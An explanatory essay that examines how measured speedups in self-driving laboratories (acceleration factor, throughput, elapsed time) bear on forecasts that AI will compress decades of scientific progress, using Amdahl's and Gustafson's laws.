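# What measured self-driving laboratory speedups imply for forecasts of AI-accelerated science

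## Self-driving laboratories and the three meanings of "speedup"

In a self-driving laboratory, machines run experiments and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. Chemists and materials scientists build these laboratories mainly to search for things like the best mix of metals for a catalyst or the reaction conditions that yield the brightest nanocrystals. There are usually far more possible recipes than anyone could try, so the order in which a laboratory tries them matters a lot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design back to Eve, a robotic system for early-stage drug discovery from 2015. Similar laboratories now work on batteries, solar cells and proteins, among other things.

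The closed loop is the repeated cycle of choosing, running, measuring and learning from an experiment without a person deciding each step. A campaign is a series of experiments aimed at one stated goal. Not every laboratory called "self-driving" fully closes the loop. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) describes some systems in which a person transfers data to the algorithm and its suggestions back to the machine, and others in which a person must take measurements or reset equipment between rounds.

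### One turn of the loop

Splitting water to make hydrogen requires a catalyst for the half of the reaction that releases oxygen. In acid, the catalysts that perform acceptably contain precious metals such as iridium. *A Critical Evaluation of a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fatehi, Thadani and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a cheaper catalyst made from cobalt, iron, manganese and lead. The search varied only the concentrations of these four metals in a solution.

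In each cycle, syringe pumps dispensed the metal-salt solutions into a vial on a scale. A robot arm loaded a glass slide into a small electrochemical cell containing the mixture, and a fixed voltage applied for three minutes left a thin film of mixed metal oxide on the glass. The machine then tested the film in a second cell, filled with dilute acid. It drove a steady current through the film for 30 minutes and recorded the voltage required; a lower voltage means a better catalyst. After each use the machine rinsed the cell ten times to keep traces of one recipe from contaminating the next. The algorithm received the voltage reading and returned four new concentrations.

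The team limited concentrations to coarse steps, which left 256 possible recipes. In two campaigns, the loop found good recipes within five experiments and reached the best-performing region in fewer than ten. The best recipes had about equal parts cobalt and lead and little or none of the other two metals. Earlier researchers had reported much the same mixture, so the campaigns confirmed a known catalyst. Fatehi and colleagues put the time needed at "on the order of hours". Ten half-hour tests alone take five hours, and choosing recipes better does not shorten each test.

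### How the algorithm picks the next recipe

This example uses Bayesian optimization, the usual method. The first of its two parts is a statistical model, fitted to the results so far, that predicts the result of every untried recipe and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) explains the most common model, the Gaussian process, which is based on the assumption that similar recipes give similar results. The uncertainty is small near recipes the laboratory has already tried and grows with distance from them.

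The other part is a rule, the acquisition function, that turns prediction and uncertainty into a single score per recipe. The laboratory runs whichever recipe scores highest. A widely used rule is expected improvement:

$$EI(x) = E[\max(0,\ f(x) - y_{\text{best}})]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the unknown result of recipe $x$, $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best result so far, and $E$ is the average over the model's probability distribution for $f(x)$. Results worse than the current best count as zero improvement, because the laboratory can always keep the recipe it has.

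This differs from picking the recipe with the highest predicted score. In a made-up example, higher scores are better and the best so far is 70. The model predicts 72 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 68 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10. A is very unlikely to beat 70 by more than a few points, while B might beat it by ten or more. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 2.0 points for A and 3.1 for B, so the loop runs B.

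A simpler rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple $\beta$ of the uncertainty to the prediction. B also scores higher under this rule with $\beta = 1$, by 78 to 73, but A scores higher with $\beta = 0.1$. Someone therefore has to choose or tune $\beta$, which sets the balance between exploiting what looks good and exploring what nobody has tried.

The model needs some data before it can predict anything, so a campaign usually starts with a handful of recipes that researchers pick at random or spread evenly over the possibilities. *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* (Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on how many recipes to start with. The loop stops when the budget runs out, when the model stops improving, or when a recipe meets the target.

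### Fewer experiments, faster experiments, less time

Researchers report at least three different quantities as the "speedup" of such a laboratory. The one with the most careful definition is the acceleration factor, which Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, write as

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}}$$

where $n_{\text{AL}}$ is the number of experiments the algorithm needs to reach a chosen target and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number a reference method needs to reach the same target. The reference method is the baseline. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues collected, the median factor is 6, and the most common baseline is picking recipes at random. The factor has no unit of time in it. It also changes with the target, since an easy target leaves little room for a good algorithm to pull ahead.

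The acceleration factor depends just as much on the baseline. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimization, already a good method, as the baseline for an agent built on the large language model Claude Opus 5, which chose each experiment by reasoning and writing code. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue dye with water, using a robot, to match a given absorbance spectrum. On one target, Bayesian optimization needed 21 cycles and the agent 10, an acceleration factor of 2.1. On another, the counts were 34 and 23, a factor of about 1.5. On the last, the agent matched the spectrum in 11 cycles and Bayesian optimization had not matched it after 48, so the factor is more than four but can't be calculated exactly. These are single runs, and some of the gap arises because the Bayesian campaigns chose their first 12 mixtures at random.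 Since 48 cycles took about four hours, the agent saved roughly 55 minutes on each of the first two targets.

Throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time, can rise without any intelligence in the choice of experiments. A cloud laboratory, for example, runs whatever commands its subscribers send. The 2025 review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* cites one company's comparison, in which a customer using the service at full capacity runs 46,620 samples a year, about five times the 8,880 in a traditional laboratory. A quoted throughput can also be higher than a platform reaches in practice. Volk and Abolhasani report that their own platform could take 1,200 measurements an hour at its limit but took closer to 100 when the reactions under study were slow.

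Elapsed time is calendar time from the start of a piece of work to its end, including waiting. Most people think of it when they hear "faster", but it is the hardest of the three to compare fairly because almost nobody does the same project twice. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a catalyst search that took five weeks, compared with 60 weeks for conventional experimentation. The ratio is twelve, but the 60 weeks are an estimate, and scientists edited the model by hand during the search to add their own chemical knowledge.

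A hypothetical project shows how much these quantities can differ. A chemist working by hand needs 60 experiments to reach a target and runs four a day. A self-driving laboratory needs 10 and runs 20 a day. In both cases, ordering materials beforehand and confirming the result afterwards take 15 days.

| | By hand | Self-driving laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments to reach the target | 60 | 10 | 6 (acceleration factor) |
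| Experiments per day | 4 | 20 | 5 (throughput) |
| Days of searching | 15 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Days of ordering and confirming | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Elapsed time in days | 30 | 15.5 | about 1.9 |

A press release could truthfully put 6, 5 or 30 in its headline. The chemist gets the answer about twice as fast.

A search can have a high acceleration factor and still take longer. Suppose each experiment takes a day, but a technician can run 60 side by side on one plate. Trying all 60 recipes then takes one day. An algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next recipe needs only ten experiments, but they take ten days. Maroulis and colleagues describe algorithms that propose recipes in batches, which recovers much of the lost time, but these algorithms choose each recipe without the results of the others in its batch.

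Published claims often mix these quantities. *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026), a feature from North Carolina State University, credits self-driving laboratories with discovery "up to 100 times faster" but names no specific baseline. It also reports that Rainbow, a system that makes light-emitting nanocrystals, can run up to 1,000 experiments a day, and it compares one day of Rainbow's work with about seven years of academic literature. As a ratio of times, that comparison would be a speedup of about 2,500. But the seven years doesn't measure how long anyone took to pursue Rainbow's target by hand, and the literature presumably contains the work of many groups with their own aims and interruptions.

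Multiplying the quantities is valid for only part of a project's time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection of 10- to 100-fold faster discovery that combines a factor of 2 from robotics, 5 to 20 from choosing experiments algorithmically, 2 to 3 from running around the clock, and up to 100 from redesigning processes to run faster. The time spent inside a loop that runs one experiment after another is the number of experiments times the time per experiment, so savings on both multiply. The combined speedup does not apply to the 15 days of ordering and confirming, which fall outside the loop.

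### What the loop covers and what it takes as given

How much of a project lies outside the loop depends on where the project starts and ends. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication. Only one of these, running the experiments, is physical. For materials, Goyal (2025), in *The Materials Genome Initiative (MGI)*, continues past the laboratory to development, certification, manufacturing and deployment, and notes that the whole process can take several decades. Together, the two lists give roughly the following stages.

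| Stage | Does a typical closed loop cover it? |
|---|---|
| Reading and weighing what is known | No |
| Choosing the question and forming a hypothesis | No; people supply the objective |
| Designing the experiment | In part; people fix the candidate space, the synthesis route and the measurement, and the algorithm sets values within them |
| Ethical approval and permits | No |
| Running the experiments | Yes |
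| Analyzing the data | Yes, for the measurement that people chose beforehand |
| Interpreting the results | Mostly no |
| Writing up and publishing | No |
| Development and optimization for a particular use | Sometimes, as a new campaign |
| Systems design, certification, manufacturing and deployment | No |

"Typical" here means closed-loop autonomy, which King places at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. At this level, people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries, and the system works within them. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also form and revise hypotheses.

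The catalyst example shows how much work can go into what a campaign takes as given. The objective was a low voltage. It did not include durability, a serious problem for cheap catalysts in acid, and the team only recorded signs of durability along the way. A direct lifetime test can take tens or hundreds of hours, so Fatehi and colleagues developed a short electrical measurement as a substitute. The candidate space, four metals varied in fixed steps, and the synthesis route both came from earlier publications. Before any campaign began, the team adapted the route by testing four deposition voltages and two deposition times.

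The team compared three test currents and chose the middle one, because bubbles made the readings at the highest current scatter more than three times as much. In the team's simulations on an existing catalyst dataset, noise slowed the search. One version of the algorithm needed an average of 152 cycles to find the 30 best catalysts without added noise, and 537 with 5 millivolts of added noise. The saving in experiments thus depended on preparation that people did beforehand, which the campaign's "hours" do not include.

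Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the best current systems "fenced-in explorers", quick and reliable inside a well-defined search space, but doubts that the molecules society most needs lie within the spaces they can search today. Coley also argues that the bottleneck in chemistry is now the slow work of making and testing physical matter rather than a lack of ideas. If so, a loop that speeds up making and testing addresses the bottleneck, and its speedup matters more than its two or three rows in the table suggest.

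Forecasts of AI-accelerated science cover all or most of the work in a field. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10, which is a tenfold reduction in elapsed time for an entire science. The best-measured figure from self-driving laboratories is a sixfold reduction in the number of experiments needed for one kind of task. How much evidence does that reduction provide that a whole science could move ten times faster?

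## Forecasts that AI will compress decades of science into years

In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) forecasts that AI will make progress in biology, medicine and neuroscience ten times faster. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" and says that he is guessing.

The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work on its own for days or weeks, order materials, and direct experiments by controlling laboratory equipment or instructing people. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.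 If it arrives in 2027, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2037.

"Years of progress" are hard to check because nobody can observe what human biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI. Amodei therefore lists results to expect, including the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, a human lifespan of about 150 years, and possible cuts of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases. Some of these extend past trends. Cancer death rates, for example, have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years, which is longer than the century of progress that the cancer prediction is meant to illustrate.

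### The argument for a tenfold rate

Amodei starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries drives most progress in biology. He means broad tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire. He estimates that roughly one such discovery arrives per year and that together they arguably account for more than half of all progress. He thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

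He then argues that the supply of talented researchers limits the rate of these discoveries more than the length of experiments does. Very few people make them, and the same people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. The successful projects were often small efforts that few people thought promising, so money probably wasn't the main constraint.

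More talent would help less if each discovery depended on the one before. Amodei grants that some discoveries do, but thinks many, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He believes that someone better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds of discoveries.

Amodei argues that powerful AI would supply the talent. He describes a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new methods, rather than a tool for analyzing data. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, though he admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, which would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

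The last step needs more than the "more than half" estimate. Suppose the major tools account for exactly half of progress and the rest carries on at its old pace. Ten times as many tools then give

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$$

times as much progress per year, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take about 9 to 18. For the full tenfold, the other half has to speed up too. A lot therefore rests on the remark that everything else mostly follows from the tools. This is plausible for laboratory biology, where a new kind of microscope gives thousands of groups something to do. It is less obvious for a study that follows patients for ten years.

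The evidence that talent is the constraint is also fairly weak. People who make several major discoveries may be unusually skilled, but they may also have better-equipped laboratories. In the 25 years before CRISPR gene editing, biologists sequenced many more bacterial genomes, which made the system's function much easier to guess, so the delay wasn't simply a failure of imagination. Amodei gives no count of discoveries or discoverers, so this part of his argument rests on his impression from having worked in the field, which is some evidence but not a measurement.

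### The delays Amodei grants

Amodei expects AI-driven progress to be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, physical laws, and constraints that people impose, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials. In biology he considers the first three the main limits, along with human constraints once trials begin. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace animal ones.

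These delays are why Amodei is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in a single year. Some discoveries have to come in order, and in one year nearly everything would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The two positions are consistent because a minimum delay limits how soon the first results arrive but not how many arrive together. For example, a treatment that needs six consecutive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months, will take three years however good the planning is. With enough animals and laboratories, a thousand such treatments could be tested in the same three years.

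The planner could finish sooner by needing fewer rounds. Amodei says in a footnote that AI may choose experiments better and learn more from the first round, so that the second can narrow in on what matters. The algorithm in a self-driving laboratory does essentially this, but his tenfold estimate doesn't depend on this extra speedup.

Clinical trials could slow this progress, but Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast, even if developers need a few tries. But the vaccine trials had the unusual advantage that infection was common enough for a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups to appear within months. Anyone testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's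 has to wait for people to develop the disease, or find an early sign that reliably predicts it. Amodei concedes that researchers might similarly double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years of his forecast without yet knowing they had done so.

He also considers whether the forecast is too low, since powerful AI could build even more powerful AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because the remaining limits have little to do with intelligence. If the delays are easier to reduce than he believes, progress should be faster than he expects.

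### Restatements in 2026

Amodei repeated the forecast several times in 2026, in a simpler form. In August he wrote that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years (The News International, *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases*, 2026). He said much the same in September, after Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). That time he added the condition that researchers be able to apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development (界面新闻, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*, 2026).

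In November, a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing changed the period to "less than 10 years" for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the 2024 essay's timeline was conditional on powerful AI. The essay also set different goals for the four diseases. It predicted only improved treatment for heart disease. For Alzheimer's, it predicted prevention but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse.

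A prediction of cured diseases is easier to check than one of "years of progress". It is also a stronger promise, because a century's worth of progress could still leave one or two of the four unsolved. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, point out that the heads of AI companies may sincerely believe over-optimistic timelines, and that such timelines help them raise money. These are reasons to discount their confidence, but they don't weaken the argument about tools and talent.

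### Other forecasts and targets

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI could perhaps cut this to months or even weeks (quoted in Agrawal and colleagues). Going from ten years to six months would be a 20-fold speedup, and going to four weeks would be about 130-fold. But ten years is roughly how long the whole path to an approved drug takes, including trials. Even Amodei allows about a year for that, so a timescale of weeks makes sense only for finding the molecule.

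Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects that by 2035 anyone should be able to marshal as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. This forecast is about an input to research and doesn't estimate how much science would result. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) agrees with the direction of company leaders' claims but is "cautiously ambivalent" about their size.

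The US government's target is much smaller. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI and advanced computing across American science. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the program, aims to double the productivity and impact of US science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the official in charge, applies that target to all US research and development spending, roughly one trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) gave the same goal a year after the launch.

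Productivity that doubles in ten years grows by about 7% a year. If "productivity" means progress per year for the same money, and it rises steadily, the decade produces as much progress as about 14 years at the old pace. Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in ten years or less.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) pairs the doubling with a promise that sounds closer to Amodei's forecast, to compress critical discoveries "from years to months". Both promises could hold if only some discoveries speed up that much, or if discovery is a small part of research and development. Checking either promise requires an agreed measure. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* urges the department to choose fewer than its current 26 challenges and define quantifiable outcomes for them. One challenge already has such outcomes, since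 it aims to make the schedule for nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger claim, that autonomous laboratories could accelerate discovery 10- to 100-fold. It cites an earlier paper for this potential speedup and does not measure it. Its example of a working system is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which handles 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person does, but that is a measure of throughput, not of the pace of discovery. The paper also argues, more interestingly, that AI agents could save time between experiments. A single materials campaign may involve more than ten facilities and months of manual coordination, and agents could take over much of that work.

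The table sets these forecasts beside the median acceleration factor that researchers have measured in self-driving laboratories.

| Source of the figure | What improves | By how much | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Progress in biology and medicine per year | At least 10 times | Arrival of powerful AI |
| Hassabis | Time to design one drug | From ten years to months or weeks | None given |
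| Genesis Mission | Productivity of American research and development | 2 times | Launch in November 2025 |
| Shin and colleagues | Speed of discovery in autonomous laboratories | 10 to 100 times | None given |
| Published laboratory studies | Experiments needed to reach a target | 6 times fewer (median) | Already measured |

The measured figure falls between the official target and Amodei's forecast, but this means very little because the five rows describe different quantities, and only the last describes something that has already happened.

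### Objections from biology

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, answered Amodei's essay on November 1, 2024. *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that many of the bottlenecks in biology are biophysical rather than computational. Cloning DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology experiments, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists cannot predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene without trying it. McCarty doubts that a superintelligence could reach its full potential in biology today, because the high-quality data needed to train it do not exist.

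Automation has its own difficulties. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that one project was failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot would have to notice the oily residue in the dish, which nobody would have listed in advance as something to measure.

McCarty and Amodei both name slow experiments and biological complexity as major obstacles, and they differ mostly about the order of events. McCarty thinks people can shorten some of the delays, for example by using the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which doubles every 9.4 minutes, instead of *E. coli*, which takes about 20. He wants faster experiments and better measurements first, partly so that researchers can train more capable AI on the results. He thinks AI would help develop these methods but isn't necessary. Amodei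 expects powerful AI to invent the faster methods.

The delays matter more when more experiments have to follow one another. Five years is enough time for about 260 successive one-week steps, but only ten successive six-month animal experiments. The objection is therefore weaker for work on cells, which McCarty discusses, than for work on animals and patients, which he leaves to others. Neither essay includes an estimate of how many successive rounds of experiments a major discovery takes, so it is hard to say who is right.

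Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that pharmaceutical executives and medical experts responded to Amodei's latest claims by arguing that AI can't bypass the drug development, trials and regulatory approval required before treatments reach patients. Amodei answers that drugs that work very well get through quickly, but this helps only if AI finds such drugs for most diseases.

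### Objections from economics

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is unlikely to have large economic effects through science within ten years. In a 2024 paper that Agrawal and colleagues quote, he estimates that AI will raise total American output by at most 0.90% and productivity by at most 0.55%, both cumulative over ten years.

Acemoglu's numbers do not directly contradict Amodei, because they leave science out. Acemoglu writes that he does not discuss revolutionary effects from "changing the process of science" because advances on that scale do not seem likely within ten years. The 0.90% is therefore an estimate of what AI does by taking over or assisting with ordinary tasks. It is not evidence that AI will do little for science, since Acemoglu assumed this before he calculated it. His judgment about science may still be right, but it needs separate evidence.

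The two forecasts also cover different periods. Acemoglu's is unconditional and covers the ten years from 2024, while Amodei's period begins when powerful AI arrives and may run well past 2034. They also predict different outcomes, and a cure for a common disease could arrive several years before it shows up in national output.

Agrawal and colleagues consider it too early to say whether Acemoglu or the optimists are right. The optimistic economist they discuss is Chad Jones, who has explored what would follow if AI raised growth to 10% a year. Jones's later work is more cautious. In a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti, growth can speed up as machines take over tasks, but output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% after 40. The tasks in the model depend on one another, so the slowest-improving ones hold back total output. This resembles Amdahl's law, in which the share of the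 work that nobody has made faster limits the speedup of the whole project. The model covers the whole economy, and biology could move faster, but Amodei's list of delays describes the same kind of constraint.

### Which premises a laboratory speedup could test

Laboratory data bear most directly on the number of experimental rounds. Amodei thinks some minimum number is unavoidable, and an acceleration factor measures how much an algorithm can reduce the number for one kind of problem. The median factor of 6 suggests that many rounds can be cut, but the factor is usually measured against random choice, and the reduction compared with a good biologist is probably smaller.

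Closed loops also offer some evidence that AI can direct physical experiments through existing equipment, an ability that Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires. The Claude agent that matched dye mixtures is a small example, though its task was far simpler than running a biology laboratory.

High throughput in self-driving laboratories shows that machines can run many experiments at once, but not whether major discoveries can be made in parallel or have to wait for one another. The history of biology would provide better evidence on that question.

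If Amodei is right that major discoveries are limited by ingenuity and mostly not by lengthy experiments, then faster experiments should not increase their rate much. A large laboratory speedup would then be weak support for his forecast. McCarty calls the speed of experiments probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. On his view the same speedup matters a great deal, but Amodei's main reason for expecting a tenfold gain from intelligence is weaker. Both constraints could limit discovery to some degree, but someone who cites fast laboratories in support of the compressed century should say which account they are relying on.

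The central premise is that AI could raise the rate of major discoveries from about one a year to ten or more. Optimization campaigns do not measure this rate. With CRISPR, a closed loop could have searched for the conditions under which gene editing works best, and might have found them with a sixth of the experiments. But someone first had to see that part of a bacterial immune system could serve as an editing tool, which took 25 years. Counting new tools each year would be a more direct test. A rise from one a year to ten should be visible within a year or two if biologists recognize the tools when they appear, although CRISPR's history suggests that recognition can take much longer.

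## Theory: how a faster stage changes the length of a whole project

A faster laboratory can shorten a project by at most the time the project used to spend in the laboratory. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about computers with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. His formula, Amdahl's law, also applies to research. Its inputs are the stage share $p$, which is the fraction of a project's original elapsed time that one stage takes, and the speedup $s$ of that stage.

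Call the original elapsed time $T$. The stage takes $pT$, and everything else takes $(1-p)T$. When the stage becomes $s$ times faster, its part shrinks to $pT/s$ while the rest stays as it was, so the new elapsed time is $(1-p)T + pT/s$. Dividing the old time by the new one cancels $T$ and gives the overall speedup:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The hypothetical chemist who spent 15 of 30 days searching has a $p$ of 0.5. If the search becomes 30 times faster, $S$ is about 1.9, which matches the speedup found by counting the days.

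Suppose instead that experiments take a fifth of a project and become six times faster. The overall speedup is $1/(0.8 + 0.2/6) = 1.2$, so a five-year project takes four years and two months. If the experiments took no time, the speedup would be $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and the project would take four years. The sixfold speedup therefore saves ten of the twelve months that faster experiments could save.

| Stage share | Stage 2 times faster | 6 times faster | 25 times faster | Instantaneous |
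|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.94 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 16.7 |

To see what a tenfold overall speedup requires, set $S = 10$ and solve for the share:

$$p = \frac{0.9}{1 - 1/s}$$

At $s = 25$ the share has to be about 0.94, so the work that gets no faster can take up only about 6% of the original time. At $s = 10$ the stage has to be the entire project. At $s = 6$ the formula gives 1.08, so no share is large enough, because a share can't exceed 1.

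Six is also a fairly generous value for $s$, since the median acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments instead of time, usually against a baseline of choosing experiments at random.

Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies the law to whole fields. In pure mathematics, perhaps 90% of the bottleneck is thinking and routine mathematical labor, which AI can speed up, so the ceiling is a tenfold gain. In commercial aviation, the share AI can speed up is perhaps 30% and the ceiling is about 1.4 times, because someone still has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace the fleets. Both percentages are guesses Duraisamy offers for the sake of argument, so they illustrate how much the ceiling depends on the share but aren't evidence of the actual share in either field.

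Amdahl's law also assumes that stages follow one another. If a team runs six weeks of experiments while waiting eight weeks for a permit, shortening the experiments to one week saves no time. When stages overlap, the law can overstate the gain.

### Waiting that robots cannot shorten

Some of a project's time is irreducible. Cells grow and patients recover at their own pace, however good the equipment is. To keep this time separate, let $u$ be its share of the original project, let $p$ be the share of the faster stage without any such waiting, and let $r$ be the speedup of everything else. Then

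$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-p-u}{r} + \dfrac{p}{s} + u}$$

Even if $r$ and $s$ are enormous, $S$ cannot exceed $1/u$. An eight-year project that includes five years of following patients will take at least five years, however fast AI does the other work. Its $u$ is 5/8, or 0.625, so $S$ is at most 1.6.

Better planning can reduce the number of these waits, though not the length of each. Take a campaign of 30 rounds, each with one day of handling and four days of cell growth, for a total of 150 days. Robots that handle the cells six times faster cut this to 125 days. An algorithm that reaches the target in five rounds, with handling at its original speed, cuts it to 25 days, because each round it avoids also saves four days of growth. For slow biological work, a high acceleration factor can therefore save much more time than high throughput, but it doesn't help with a wait that happens only once,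 such as a five-year follow-up.

### Projects that depend on one another

Large problems usually take a series of projects, each starting from the results of the last. Suppose that answering some question takes 20 projects of two years each, and that experiments fill half of each project. If experiments become six times faster, each project takes one year and two months, and the series takes about 23 years instead of 40. The whole series speeds up by the same factor as each project, about 1.7. Even if experiments took no time, the series would still take 20 years.

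When the links speed up by different amounts, the slowest ones account for most of the total time. Suppose ten of the 20 rounds become ten times shorter and the other ten don't change. The average of the speedups is 5.5, but the chain shrinks from 40 years to 2 + 20 = 22 years, a speedup of only 1.8.

Running more projects in parallel raises output but doesn't shorten a chain of projects in which each depends on the one before. An institute running ten two-year projects at a time finishes five a year, and one running a hundred finishes 50. Each project still takes two years, so a chain of 20 still takes 40 years. A field could therefore make ten times as much progress per year, as Amodei forecasts for biology, without any single project getting faster, provided that most projects don't depend on one another's results.

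Parallel work does shorten a chain in one way, by removing the failed attempts from it. Suppose there are five possible approaches to a step, each takes two years to try, and only one works. Trying them in turn takes six years on average, while trying all five at once takes two. The successful attempts must still happen in sequence, because each needs the result of the one before.

### Spending the saved time on a larger search

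In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people who get a faster computer often run a bigger problem in the same time instead of the old problem in less time. Researchers with a faster laboratory may do the same. If a project keeps its old length and still spends a share $p$ of it in the faster stage, the amount of work it gets done, compared with before, is

$$W = (1-p) + ps$$

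With $p = 0.2$ and $s = 6$, Gustafson's law gives a speedup of $0.8 + 1.2 = 2$. Amdahl's law gives 1.2 for the same laboratory, but the two laws don't conflict, because Gustafson's law compares the old and new ways of doing a bigger project. In the old laboratory, six times as many experiments would have taken 1.2 times the length of the original project, and the other work another 0.8, so the bigger project would have taken twice as long as the original. Experiments would have filled 60% of that time, and Amdahl's law with $p = 0.6$ and $s = 6$ also gives 2.

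The bigger project may not be worth twice as much. If the quality of random recipes follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 60 about 2.3, so six times as many experiments increase the gain over the mean by about half. But a larger search can also determine whether a project succeeds at all. If each experiment has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 10% with ten experiments and about 45% with 60. When a failed project has to be started again, the larger search reduces the average wait for a success, even though each attempt takes as long as before.

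Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, describes Gustafson's law as a way to handle more routine problems in the same time, and doubts that it helps with exploring new ones. This fits a closed loop fairly well, because a bigger search covers more of the recipes that people have allowed but doesn't add new kinds of recipe.

### Models in which a gain passes through in full

Some models of research have no such ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues describe science as four stages (finding a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it) and multiply their productivities:

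$$\text{discoveries per scientist per period} = \alpha \times \beta A \times \gamma \times \delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, and $\beta A$ is the chance that it then finds an idea worth pursuing, which grows with the stock of existing ideas $A$. The chance that a tested design succeeds is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the number of tests a scientist can run per period. An algorithm that needs a sixth of the tests raises $\gamma$ sixfold, so the product also rises sixfold, whatever share of the project testing used to take.

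This follows from the assumption that the team always has enough scientists to run every test it needs within the period. Suppose a successful design takes 60 tests on average and a scientist can run four a month. A team that wants to finish in a month then needs 15 scientists. If a better algorithm cuts the 60 tests to ten, the team needs only 2.5 scientists on average. But questions and ideas come no faster than before, so the team makes its next discovery with fewer people and no sooner.

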